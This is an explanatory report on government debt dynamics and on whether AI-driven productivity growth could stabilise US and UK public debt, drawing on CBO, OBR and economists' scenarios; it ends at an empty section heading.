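# Public finances if AI-driven growth comes late or never

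## What decides whether a government's debt keeps rising?

Governments that spend more than they collect in taxes borrow the difference, mostly by selling bonds, and the unpaid total is the public debt. In many rich countries, that debt now roughly equals a year's economic output, and ageing populations are pushing up the cost of pensions and health care. A government in this position can raise taxes, cut spending, or hope that the economy outgrows the debt. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed that hope. If AI makes workers and firms much more productive, incomes and tax revenue rise, and the same debt becomes smaller relative to the economy. This depends on growth in the whole economy, which can lag years behind what AI systems are able to do.

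US officials disagree about how much economic growth would solve the country's debt problem. In September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." In October Phillip Swagel, director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, said it would take 5% to 6% a year after inflation, and doubted that growth alone would be enough. Ma (2026) reported both estimates in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*.

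### The debt equation

Four quantities enter it:

- The *debt ratio* is government debt as a percentage of one year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Economists use the ratio because a larger economy yields more tax and can carry more debt.
- The *primary balance* is government revenue minus spending, leaving out interest on the debt. A negative primary balance is a *primary deficit*.
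- The interest rate, *r*, is the average rate the government pays on all its debt.
- The growth rate, *g*, is the yearly growth of GDP.

Both rates must include inflation (nominal rates) or both must leave it out (real rates). Either pair gives the same result, because inflation cancels.

Suppose a government owes an amount D at the end of this year, when GDP is Y. Next year it owes interest of r × D and runs a primary deficit, and it borrows to cover both. Its debt becomes D × (1 + r) plus the primary deficit. GDP meanwhile grows to Y × (1 + g). Dividing the one by the other gives:

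next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + primary deficit

with the primary deficit as a share of next year's GDP. The first term tracks the old debt. When r is above g, the fraction is larger than one, and the old debt grows relative to the economy even if taxes cover every other expense. When r is below g, the old debt shrinks relative to the economy. The second term is new borrowing for everything except interest.

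Setting next year's ratio equal to this year's, and writing d for the debt ratio, gives the primary balance that holds the debt steady:

debt-stabilising primary balance = d × (r − g)/(1 + g)

If a country has debt of 100% of GDP, an interest rate of 4%, growth of 4% and a primary deficit of 2% of GDP, its old debt stays the same size relative to the economy because the interest rate equals the growth rate. Each year's primary deficit then adds 2 percentage points to the debt ratio, which rises to 102% after one year, 104% after two and 140% after 20. The debt-stabilising primary balance is zero, so to stop the rise through taxes and spending alone, the country would have to eliminate the entire primary deficit.

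If the interest rate is 5% and growth stays at 4%, the debt ratio reaches 165% after 20 years. The annual rise grows from 3.0 points in the first year to about 3.6 in the twentieth, because interest accrues on a growing debt. Holding the ratio at 100% now requires a primary surplus of 0.96% of GDP (100 × 0.01/1.04). At a debt ratio of 200%, the same interest and growth rates require a surplus of 1.92%. Because the required surplus is proportional to the debt ratio, a country whose ratio has doubled must improve its primary balance by twice as much to offset the same rise in interest rates or fall in growth.

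The equation fits real budgets closely. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts US federal debt at $30.2 trillion, or 99.4% of GDP, at the end of fiscal year 2025, and interest costs for 2026 at $1.04 trillion, an average rate of about 3.4%. The same figures imply nominal GDP growth of about 5%. At these rates, the existing debt, with interest, falls to 97.8% of GDP during 2026, and a primary deficit of 2.6% of GDP raises the total to 100.4%, close to CBO's own figure of 100.6%. The US debt ratio therefore rises in 2026 even though the interest rate is still well below the growth rate.

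The rate r is an average over bonds of all ages, many of which the government sold years ago at lower rates. A jump in market rates therefore reaches the budget gradually, as old bonds fall due and the Treasury replaces them. On September 25, 2026, the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.23%, compared with the 4.1% that CBO had assumed for the year (Ma, 2026, *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge*). The average rate on the whole debt was still far lower, but it will rise too if yields stay that high.

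### Does an interest rate below the growth rate make debt safe?

When g is above r, the debt-stabilising primary balance is negative. In a purely mechanical sense, the government can then afford any constant primary deficit, because the debt ratio will not rise without limit. If the illustrative country's interest rate were 3% and nothing else changed, its debt ratio would still climb, but ever more slowly, and would level off at 208%.

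In *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (2019), Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), observed that the interest rate on safe US government debt had more often than not been below the growth rate. If that pattern held, the government could keep rolling over its debt without ever raising taxes to repay it. Blanchard also argued that public debt harms society less than economists usually assumed. Debt draws savings away from private investment, but society loses less if that investment would have earned little.

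Blanchard warned that investors' beliefs about a government's debt can be self-fulfilling. Investors who think the debt is safe accept a low interest rate, which keeps it safe, while those who think it is risky demand a higher rate, which adds to the burden and makes the debt riskier. He added that his purpose was "not to argue for more public debt".

*R Minus G Negative*, by the IMF economists Mauro and Zhou (2020), asks whether a negative r minus g is a reason to worry less about government debt, and answers "not really". It finds that the gap was no higher before governments defaulted than in normal times. The rate on new borrowing did rise before defaults, often jumping sharply and only shortly beforehand. The average rate, which is the one in the debt equation, therefore gave no warning.

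The historical average of r minus g is less reassuring than it looks. Commenting on Mauro and Zhou's data, Checherita-Westphal and Domingues Semeano noted that r minus g was negative on average for advanced economies over the full sample, but positive before the Second World War and again after the 1980s. The post-war decades and the inflation of the 1970s account for most of the negative average. r minus g has also varied widely in Britain. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, puts its peacetime range at roughly plus 10 percentage points in the early 1930s to beyond minus 10 in the mid-1970s, with a long-run average between zero and half a point.

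Lian, Presbitero and Wiriadinata (2020) found that interest rates in high-debt countries rose more after an unexpected fall in output, and more when global markets turned volatile. In a VoxEU article, they also reported that high debt went with a greater likelihood of r minus g rising and turning positive. These are associations, and high-debt countries differ from others in many ways. The results were also stronger for countries that borrow in foreign currency, which the United States and Britain hardly do. Still, the finding about output matters for any plan to grow out of debt, because if expected growth fails to appear, g falls, and in a heavily indebted country r may well rise at the same time.

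Blanchard and the IMF papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because Blanchard's argument concerns the average cost of debt if low rates last, while the IMF papers concern the chance that they don't. Since 2019 the evidence has shifted toward the IMF papers' concern. *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) compares CBO's long-term projections from 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 projection, the average interest rate on US debt passed the growth rate in 2046 and exceeded it by 0.19 percentage points in 2055. The 2026 projection brings the crossing forward 15 years, to 2031, and the gap reaches 0.63 percentage points in 2056.

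Rising debt can also push up r by itself. Swagel's rule of thumb, as Ma reported it, is that each extra percentage point on the debt ratio adds 0.015 points to long-term interest rates. Over the 74-point rise that CBO projects for the next 30 years, that comes to about 1.1 points. The OBR got a similar result from a model of the British economy, in which debt of 300% of GDP instead of 95% raises the interest rate by 2.2 points, or about 0.011 per point of debt. In both estimates, rates rise smoothly with debt, but the OBR cautions that real bond markets tend to move abruptly. AI could also affect r, since firms borrow heavily to build data centres.

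CBO estimates that if interest rates climb gradually to one percentage point above its projections, US debt will reach 222% of GDP in 2056 instead of 175%. Ma reported these figures from a letter Swagel sent to the Senate in September 2026. The effect is smaller over ten years because higher rates apply to existing bonds only when they mature and are refinanced. *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026), by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington group that campaigns for lower deficits, summarises a second CBO analysis. In that analysis, rates between half a point and one and a half points higher put the debt at 124% to 133% of GDP in 2036, against 120% in the original projection.

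### Where the United States and Britain start

All these comparisons need a *baseline projection*, an official estimate of the budget's path if current policy continues. Forecasters have to decide what "current policy" means, and their choice greatly affects the result.

CBO (2026) assumes that tax and spending laws stay as they are, so temporary tax cuts expire on schedule. Under this assumption, it projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, passing the 1946 record of 106%. CBO's longer projection has debt reaching 175% of GDP in 2056.

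Auerbach and Gale expect Congress to behave as it usually does, so they assume it will make the temporary parts of the 2025 tax law permanent and keep spending on public services in line with prices and, outside defence, population. Debt then reaches 211% of GDP in 2056. That figure is probably too low, because they kept CBO's interest rates even though their projected debt is higher than CBO's. It also does not account for the Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 against many of the new US tariffs. Auerbach and Gale estimate that losing half of the projected tariff revenue would add another 16 percentage points of GDP by 2056.

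In the OBR's long-term baseline, Britain's debt rises from about 95% of GDP in 2030-31 to roughly 300% in 2075-76. Even the starting point is optimistic, because it assumes that the government turns a primary deficit of 1.4% of GDP in 2025-26 into a surplus of 1.5% in 2030-31, which would be the largest since 2000-01. Successive governments have announced similar improvements since the pandemic and then postponed them.

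| Projection | Debt, mid-2030s | Debt, mid-2050s | Primary deficit, mid-2050s | Interest, mid-2050s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, current law (CBO) | 120% | 175% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| US, current policy (Auerbach and Gale) | 129% | 211% | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| UK baseline (OBR) | 98% | 154% | 3.0% | 6.5% |

*All figures are percentages of GDP.*

Britain's figure of 300% is far above the US one mostly because the British projection runs further into the future. In the mid-2050s, the British ratio is the lower of the two. The path of debt also depends heavily on *indexation*, the rule by which a tax threshold or benefit rises each year. The OBR assumes that personal tax thresholds rise with earnings, which keeps the tax system in roughly its present shape. In the US projection, thresholds lag behind incomes, so income tax takes a slowly growing share. When the OBR instead assumed that British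 thresholds rise only with prices, debt in 2075-76 came to about 150% of GDP, half the baseline. That policy would be harsh, because a full-time worker on the minimum wage would be paying the 40% rate by the late 2060s.

The OBR describes its baseline as an illustration, not a forecast, because no country could stay on such a path. Interest would absorb an ever-larger share of national income, and some future government would almost certainly raise taxes or cut spending well before the 2070s. The 300% figure is best read as a measure of how far revenue would fall short of spending under today's policies. The same applies to CBO's 175%, though a 30-year path to that level is less far-fetched.

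Ageing, health care and interest drive the debt in both Britain and the United States. In Britain, the OBR projects that health spending will rise from 8% of GDP in 2030-31 to 13% in 2075-76, and the state pension from 5% to around 9%, while revenue before interest stays at about 41%. Ageing explains only part of the rise in health spending. The OBR also assumes that productivity grows more slowly in health care than in the rest of the economy, so the same treatment takes a rising share of national income. For the United States, the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Seven Key Takeaways from the Congressional Budget Office's February 25, 2026 Projection* (2026) shows Social Security, the public pension, rising from 5.2% of GDP in 2025 to 6.0% in 2056, and Medicare, the health programme for older people, from 3.3% to 5.5%. Most other US programmes shrink relative to the economy, so the primary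 deficit stays near 2% throughout.

Most of the projected rise in the US debt ratio comes from primary deficits, which exclude interest. These deficits, at around 2.1% of GDP a year, add up to a little over 60 of the 74 percentage points by which the ratio rises over 30 years. Interest is the fastest-growing item in the budget, rising from 3.3% of GDP in 2026 to 6.9% in 2056 and overtaking Social Security in 2047, and it largely explains the growth of the deficit in dollars. But economic growth cancels most of its effect on the debt ratio as long as the interest rate on the debt stays close to the economy's growth rate. When Auerbach and Gale froze the average interest rate at its 2027 level, debt still reached 152% of GDP in 2056. Low rates would slow the rise, but stopping it would take a smaller primary deficit or much faster growth.

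### On time, late or never

Three cases cover whether and when AI supplies that growth. In the *on-time* case, AI raises economy-wide growth within a few years. In the *late* case, this takes a decade or more. In the *never* case, AI makes no noticeable difference to growth, however capable the systems become. For the first ten years, the late and never cases look the same in the budget figures, and the government keeps borrowing in both.

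The size of the boost matters as much as its date, and public debate often confuses two very different sizes. Fiscal studies of AI usually model the smaller one, an extra 0.5 to 1 point of growth a year. The productivity estimates that the OBR cites range from under 0.2 to 0.8 points. CBO expects US growth after inflation to average 1.7% over the next 30 years, with some benefit from AI already included, so an extra point would bring it to 2.7%. The larger one is *transformative growth*, in which the economy expands at several times its historical rate, year after year, because machines take over much of the work of producing and inventing.

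In the illustrative country, an extra point of growth from the first year leaves debt at 119% of GDP after 20 years instead of 140%, but the ratio is still rising. With the primary deficit fixed at 2% of GDP and the interest rate at 4%, holding debt at 100% of GDP requires growth of 6.1%, just over two points above the country's original rate.

The same calculation helps explain the disagreement in Washington. With debt at 100% of GDP, a primary deficit of 2.6% and an interest rate of 4.5%, the middle of Swagel's assumed range, nominal growth has to reach 7.3% to hold the debt ratio steady. After subtracting 2% for inflation, that means real growth of 5.3%, which is within Swagel's 5% to 6% and about three times what CBO projects. At the present average interest rate of 3.4%, real growth of about 4% is enough. That is the top of the 3.5% to 4% range that Ma quotes from the Penn Wharton Budget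 Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Bessent's 3% growth would hold the ratio steady only if the interest rate stays at 3.4% and the primary deficit falls to about 1.5% of GDP.

Faster growth might bring about part of the necessary fall in the primary deficit by raising tax revenue, but it also raises wages and therefore future pension payments. An extra half or full percentage point of growth from AI would therefore slow the rise in US debt without stopping it, unless the primary deficit also shrank. To stabilise the debt with today's primary deficit and market interest rates, AI would have to deliver something much closer to transformative growth.

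## How much growth do budget projections count on, and how reliable have they been?

Official forecasters already count on some growth from AI, but far less than it would take to stabilise the debt. In the United States, CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage point a year to the growth of *total factor productivity* (TFP) over the coming decade. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is the usual measure of technical progress. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports this figure and notes that CBO has published no equivalent for later years. CBO's debt projection runs to 2056, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 30-year path depends on AI.

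CBO's allowance for AI over the coming decade is small: a tenth of a point of extra TFP growth in businesses outside farming, which make up about three-quarters of the economy. In one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, half a point of extra TFP growth raises GDP by about 5% after ten years, once firms have responded by investing more. Scaled down in proportion, CBO's allowance would make the US economy about 1% larger in 2036 than it would be without AI. Gaudette and Moller (2026) note in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, that CBO now expects GDP to grow by an average of 1.8% a year over the decade. Its previous outlook, which did not highlight generative AI, projected 1.6%. On the same scaling, AI accounts for about half of that increase.

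### What Britain's forecast assumes

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes a five-year forecast twice a year. Its March *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts that productivity growth will rise to 1.0% a year in the medium term, with total factor productivity (TFP) contributing 0.8 percentage points. The OBR attributed the pick-up in TFP to the fading of past economic shocks, reforms to planning rules, and the adoption of AI. The October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the medium term, and that total productivity growth will reach 1.1% in 2031. AI therefore accounts for a little under a fifth of the forecast productivity growth.

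The OBR thinks the eventual effect could be much larger, and explains why in *Forecasting productivity* (2025), a paper that accompanied the November 2025 budget. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), the OBR's analysis has AI adding up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of that decade. A five-year forecast ends at about the point where the larger gains would begin, so even if the upper estimate proves right, most of the money would come too late to help the present government meet its targets.

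Britain's fiscal plans have so little room for error that losing even a fifth of a point of growth could affect whether the government meets its main target. That target is a surplus in 2029-30 on the *current budget*, which excludes investment spending. In October 2026 the OBR expected the government to meet it with £15 billion to spare. A year earlier, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) tested what would happen if productivity grew by 0.5% a year, about half the rate in its central forecast, and found that the current budget in 2029-30 would be £28 billion worse. If the effect is proportional, losing AI's 0.2 points would cost roughly £11 billion, most of the margin. The true figure for 2029-30 is probably somewhat lower, because the OBR expects AI's contribution to build up over several years.

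Forecasts can also depend on AI implicitly. Forecasters base their long-run productivity assumptions largely on past growth, which came from a series of new technologies. Dynan and colleagues cite the economist Charles Jones's finding that output per head has risen at a roughly constant pace for a century and a half, even though major technologies arrived only occasionally. On that view, AI may be what keeps growth at its usual rate as the gains from older inventions run out. A forecaster who projects the historical average would then already be relying on AI, or on something equally useful. If AI disappointed, growth could fall short of the baseline by much more than the 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points that CBO and the OBR attribute to it.

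### Growing out of debt as a political claim

Politicians and business leaders have promised much more than this. At a Group of 20 meeting in North Carolina, Bessent said that the world was awash in debt and that the only way out was to grow. Rebecca Patterson, discussing the remark in the September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?*, presumed that he had AI in mind. Elon Musk was more explicit in a late 2025 podcast interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, where he described AI and robotics as pretty much the only thing that could solve the US debt problem.

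Patterson looked for forecasts that would support the Treasury Secretary. Private economists generally expected US growth to slow over the next decade, mainly because the workforce would grow more slowly, and the IMF also expected slower growth. The only faster forecast came from the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president. By Patterson's account, it expected two years of 4% growth. Patterson calculated that holding the debt ratio steady would require 4% growth every year for a decade. Two years of 4% growth would leave GDP about 4% higher than two years of 2% growth, and the debt ratio would then start rising again.

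Her guest, Natasha Sarin, co-founder of the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre that analyses federal policy, gave a similar figure for the growth required. She said only very optimistic technologists projected growth near that rate, and that it was hard to treat as the base case.

Britain's budget does not formally rely on such claims. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether the Treasury's long-term fiscal modelling included assumptions about AI, the minister, Reynolds (2025), referred them in *Fiscal Policy* to the OBR and its productivity assumption. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also uses the OBR's forecast to show that the government is meeting its fiscal rules. Whatever a chancellor says about AI, the official figures will include only the OBR's 0.2 points, just as CBO's projections include only its 0.1. The White House makes its own forecasts, and the nearest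 thing to an official forecast supporting Bessent is the Council of Economic Advisers' two years of 4%. That is a fifth of the period that Patterson's calculation requires.

Legislators can still run deficits in the hope of a change that no forecast includes, because a baseline projection does not oblige them to act. CBO can project that debt will rise to 175% of GDP, and Congress can leave taxes and spending as they are. Legislators who do so either accept that path or expect something to change it, such as faster growth or a later Congress willing to raise taxes. That expectation is not recorded in the budget and affects it only by leading legislators to put off tax rises and spending cuts.

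It is much harder to establish how much of today's borrowing comes from hopes for AI. Tax rises and spending cuts are unpopular, and that alone could explain why governments delay them. At most, AI gives governments a new and more respectable reason for a delay they might have chosen anyway. Britain was postponing its plans to reduce borrowing well before AI entered the fiscal debate. The OBR now forecasts that borrowing will fall to around 2% of GDP in 2029-30, two years later than it expected in November 2022. It attributes the slippage to unexpected shocks, weaker growth than forecast, and decisions to delay, and does not list optimism about AI among the causes.

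### What the growth figures show in late 2026

Forecasters would have grounds to revise their numbers up if AI were already raising growth substantially. So far, its effect on measured output has come mostly from building AI rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that data centre construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The investment is enormous, but most of it is spent on imports, which add to other countries' GDP. Furman put the total at about 0.6% after including the extra activity generated by the accompanying stock market boom. He described the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

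Construction raises GDP while it lasts, and so does spending by people whose shares have gone up, but neither makes the economy grow faster year after year. Changing the path of the debt would take a lasting rise in productivity growth, and Furman found little sign of one.

British data are no clearer. In September 2026, 30% of British businesses reported using at least one type of AI, up from 15% two years earlier. The OBR reasoned that if AI were raising productivity, growth should speed up first in the industries that produce AI and later in those that adopt it. It found that output per worker in information and communication grew 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 5.6% before the pandemic. In professional, scientific and technical services, growth rose from 1.1% to 3.7%.

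Those are the industries where an AI effect should show up. But growth also picked up in industries where AI probably matters less for now, from 1.1% to 3.2% in hotels and restaurants and from 1.2% to 2.4% in wholesale and retail. Growth in finance, a plausible early adopter, slowed from 2.5% to 0.3%. A general recovery would produce much of the same pattern, and figures for single industries over 18 months are volatile. The OBR left its forecast for medium-term TFP growth unchanged.

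The Treasury was less cautious, noting in the October budget that productivity growth had exceeded 2% in the previous year. That is about double the rate the OBR expects in the medium term. The OBR expects growth in trend productivity, which strips out temporary ups and downs, to slow to 0.7% in 2027, largely because the conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices. One year of high growth is weak evidence of a new trend, particularly when government statisticians have just revised the productivity figures heavily.

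Surveyed experts expect larger effects from AI than CBO or the OBR assume. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and AI specialists for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), and according to Gaudette and Moller, the Budget Lab at Yale ran the results through its budget model. In the podcast, Sarin said the Budget Lab's moderate case has productivity growing about 2.5% a year over the next ten years, up from an average of 1.8% over the last decade. She called this significant but not unprecedented, since the United States saw something similar in the decade after the internet took off.

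| Forecast or scenario | Extra growth per year | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBO baseline | 0.1 point of TFP growth | Next ten years |
| OBR central forecast | 0.2 points of productivity growth | By the medium term |
| OBR upper estimate, as reported by Bloomberg | Up to 0.8 points of productivity growth | Within ten years |
| Dynan and colleagues' scenarios | 0.5 or 1 point of TFP growth, on top of CBO's | Next 30 years |
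| Budget Lab's moderate case, as described by Sarin | About 0.7 points of productivity growth above the last decade's average | Next ten years |

*Dynan and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations and attach no probabilities to them.*

The experts' moderate case is several times more optimistic than the official baselines, but it still falls short of what the politicians' claims require. GDP growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in total hours worked. If productivity grew by 2.5% a year, hours would have to rise by about 1.5% a year for GDP to grow by 4%. In the consensus forecast that Patterson cited, the workforce instead holds growth back.

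There is a serious argument that all these numbers are too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, missed by the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

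Todd's result is a reason not to treat CBO's tenth of a point as a ceiling. However, the forecasts he scored were mostly about what AI systems can do and how much they sell, and neither translates directly into national productivity. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. That is about a third of 1% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Customers may gain much more than they pay, so revenue may understate the benefit, but any such gain has yet to show clearly in the productivity figures.

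### How far official forecasts have missed

Forecasters of national productivity have tended to be too optimistic, the opposite error from those whom Todd scored. The OBR's record is unusually well documented, partly because it regularly reports its own errors. In *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, the OBR acknowledged that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic and that over ten years it had lowered its medium-term assumption from about 2.2% a year to 1¼%. The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, identifies November 2017 as the largest single cut in *Trend setters*, its study of these revisions. The OBR then took 0.6 points off its forecast for the final year after deciding to give more weight to what had happened since the 2008 financial crisis.

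Forecasters' basic error was to assume that productivity would return at least part of the way to its old trend once the damage from the crisis had faded. British output per person had grown by around 2% a year before the crisis, but productivity repeatedly failed to recover as they expected. In March 2026 the OBR calculated that GDP per person would be around 30% higher if the earlier trend had continued.

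In November 2025 the OBR cut its medium-term productivity growth assumption again, from 1.3% to 1.0%. It explained that productivity had undershot its forecasts "despite several substantial downgrades since 2010". The whole reduction came from TFP growth, which the OBR lowered from 1.1% to 0.8%. The lower forecast takes account of possible gains from AI.

The downgrade alone would have reduced tax revenue by about £16 billion in 2029-30, or a little over £5 billion for each tenth of a point. That is close to the cost implied by the OBR's low-productivity scenario. The OBR still raised its revenue forecast by £16 billion, because other changes more than offset the loss. It had also raised its forecasts for inflation and wages, and higher pay brings in extra tax when income tax thresholds are frozen, because more of it falls into higher tax bands. The OBR also expected more of national income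 to go to workers and less to company profits, and it puts the effective tax rate on labour income at around 40%, compared with 17% on profits.

This episode shows how a growth shortfall can stay hidden in a budget for a while. Britain became less productive than the OBR had expected, but revenue held up because prices and wages rose faster. Forecast spending in 2029-30 also rose by £22 billion, partly because inflation raises welfare payments and debt interest, so forecast borrowing was £6 billion higher before any new policies. The OBR warned that such offsetting changes might not recur. Without them, a downgrade of the same size would have used up the government's entire £15 billion margin in October 2026.

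In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistics agency, published a new method for estimating hours worked. The old estimates had undercounted annual leave and so overstated hours worked. With the lower hours, estimated growth in productivity per hour between 2010 and 2024 rises from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. The OBR notes that some of its past forecasts now look less over-optimistic, and that Britain's slowdown after the financial crisis looks more like that of other rich countries.

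The revision means that the forecasts of output per hour may have been better than they seemed, but it did not add any income for the government to tax, so tax revenue was still as disappointing as before. Output per worker, which the OBR regards as the measure that matters for the budget, grew by 0.7% a year on the new figures, compared with 0.6% on the old ones.

Budget forecasts also go wrong for reasons other than productivity. Since 2010, the median gap between the OBR's three-year-ahead borrowing forecasts and actual borrowing has been £34 billion, more than twice the current margin. The OBR estimates a 56% chance of meeting the main target. Based on past shocks, it estimates a 60% chance that the 2031-32 budget will be between a surplus of 1.0% of GDP and a deficit of 4.4%. The plausible effects of AI over five years are well within that range.

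### Does optimism do damage?

Governments' own forecasts have been worse than those of the OBR, which is independent and has no obvious reason to flatter the government. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments expected faster growth and healthier budgets than they got, and the errors were larger for longer forecasts. Budget balances were worse than forecast by an average of 0.2% of GDP after one year, 0.8% after two and 1.5% after three.

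Frankel also found that the bias was larger during booms, when governments tended to treat good times as permanent and saw no need to save. The large US surpluses that CBO projected in 2001 never materialised, which shows that a nonpartisan agency can make a similar mistake. If heavy investment in AI and rising share prices lift tax revenue for a few years, governments may likewise mistake the extra money for the start of a new trend.

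Fiscal rules did not prevent optimistic forecasts. Frankel found that euro-area governments, which had to keep their deficits under a common limit, made even more optimistic forecasts than other governments. A finance minister who must show a deficit below the limit can cut spending, or can avoid immediate cuts by assuming more growth. Chile avoided the bias by having panels of independent experts make the key estimates. In Britain, the OBR overestimated productivity growth for more than a decade, which suggests that independence removes the political motive for optimism but does not make productivity easy to predict.

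A forecast that turns out too high leaves a government short of money. It may also do harm because people borrow and spend based on it. This effect is hard to test for, because countries that receive optimistic forecasts may differ from others in ways that also affect what happens next, and an unforeseen disaster makes any earlier forecast look too optimistic. Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems found a way to test for it in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (2022), using IMF forecasts.

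The IMF appoints a mission chief for each member country to lead the team that assesses its economy. Mission chiefs move from country to country, and Beaudry and Willems showed that some are consistently more optimistic than others wherever they work. A country that happens to get an optimistic chief therefore receives a rosier forecast for reasons that have little to do with its own prospects. By comparing countries under more and less optimistic chiefs, the economists could separate the effect of optimism from that of bad luck. They found that over-optimistic growth forecasts made later recessions, fiscal problems and balance-of-payments difficulties more likely. This seemed to happen because governments and private borrowers took on more debt when the outlook was too bright.

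The result may not fully apply to the United States or Britain, where an IMF team's view has less influence than in countries that depend on the IMF for advice or loans. But the mechanism can work without the IMF, because households, firms and governments can all borrow against growth they expect from AI, and their debts remain if the growth does not come.

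## If the growth arrives, how far does it lower the debt?

In the mildest of Dynan and colleagues' four scenarios, AI adds half a percentage point a year to US TFP growth over the next 30 years, on top of the small boost from AI that CBO already assumes, and all incomes rise in proportion. Federal debt then reaches 136% of GDP in 2056 instead of 175%. That 39-point difference is about half of the rise that CBO projects, but debt is still far above the 1946 record of 106%.

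In 2025, CBO calculated how faster productivity growth would change GDP, interest rates, revenue and spending. Dynan and colleagues applied those changes to CBO's 2026 projection, with one adjustment to spending. In their scenario, annual TFP growth in nonfarm businesses rises from 1.1% to 1.6%, and GDP is 10% above the baseline after 20 years and 16% after 30.

### Where the 39 points come from

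An economy that is 16% larger yields roughly 16% more tax, but if the government also spends 16% more, its primary deficit is the same share of GDP as before. The debt ratio falls only if revenue grows faster than GDP, spending grows more slowly than GDP, or growth shrinks the old debt relative to the economy by more than higher interest rates add to it.

Revenue grows slightly faster than GDP because US income tax thresholds lag behind incomes. CBO estimates this effect at only 0.14% of GDP after 30 years, and it accounts for 2 of the 39 points. KfW (2026), Germany's state development bank, emphasized the tax system more in its own simulation of an AI boom, in which revenue grows faster than the economy while spending depends mainly on demography. CBO's figures support the spending point much more strongly than the revenue point.

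Spending that falls behind GDP accounts for 30 points. Social Security links a new retiree's pension to wages, which rise with productivity. After that, the pension rises only with prices, so faster growth doesn't raise the pensions of people who have already retired. CBO assumes that Medicare spending per patient eventually follows GDP per person, but leaves it unchanged for the first ten years of its growth scenarios. It treats Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, in much the same way, except that rising incomes also reduce the number who qualify. Spending on food aid, veterans' benefits and several other programmes does not respond to growth.

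Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, pays for defence, transport, research and much else. CBO assumes that it does not rise with the extra GDP. Dynan and colleagues were not convinced that it would dwindle indefinitely, so they let it rise with prices for ten years and then, after a transition, with GDP. It still falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

The last 7 points are the net effect of a larger economy, which shrinks the old debt relative to GDP, and higher interest rates, which add to the debt. CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by roughly as much as it raises TFP growth. In the debt equation, r then rises along with g, so the old debt shrinks only a little relative to GDP. If interest rates did not rise, debt in 2056 would be another 12 points lower.

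This breakdown implies that most of the improvement depends on what Congress does with the money. If Congress kept revenue and non-interest spending at the shares of GDP in CBO's baseline, only the last 7 points of the improvement would remain, and debt would reach about 168% of GDP despite 30 years of faster growth.

### Who receives the extra income

If the same growth benefits only the top fifth of households, Dynan and colleagues estimate that debt is 49 points lower than in the baseline and 10 points lower than when everyone gains. Households in the top fifth pay an average of 25.9% of income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households, so each extra dollar of GDP brings in more revenue. By the thirtieth year, the higher rate raises about an extra 0.7% of GDP a year. Poorer households, whose incomes have not risen, are more likely to stay on Medicaid, which offsets a small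 part of the gain.

In a variant with job losses, unemployment ends up one percentage point higher and labour force participation one point lower. About 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time. The debt figure is again 49 points, mostly because Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up for the lost labour, so GDP is unchanged, and leave out the extra benefits that the jobless would claim. If the job losses did reduce GDP, debt would fall by less.

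Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario doubles the boost to TFP growth to one percentage point a year. GDP is 35% above the baseline after 30 years, but all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth, and three times as many workers leave the labour market as in the milder job-loss scenario. Debt is again 49 points lower, despite the larger boost, because they assume that the government collects only 15% of the additional capital income. If the same income went to both workers and owners in the top fifth, and the government taxed it at 25.9%, debt would be 94 points lower and would end at about 81% of GDP. This is their only case in which US debt ends up lower relative to GDP than it is today.

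These calculations hold tax rates and benefit rules fixed while most households gain nothing for 30 years. A government that responded by raising benefits or cutting taxes for those households would give up some of the improvement.

### CBO's own growth scenarios

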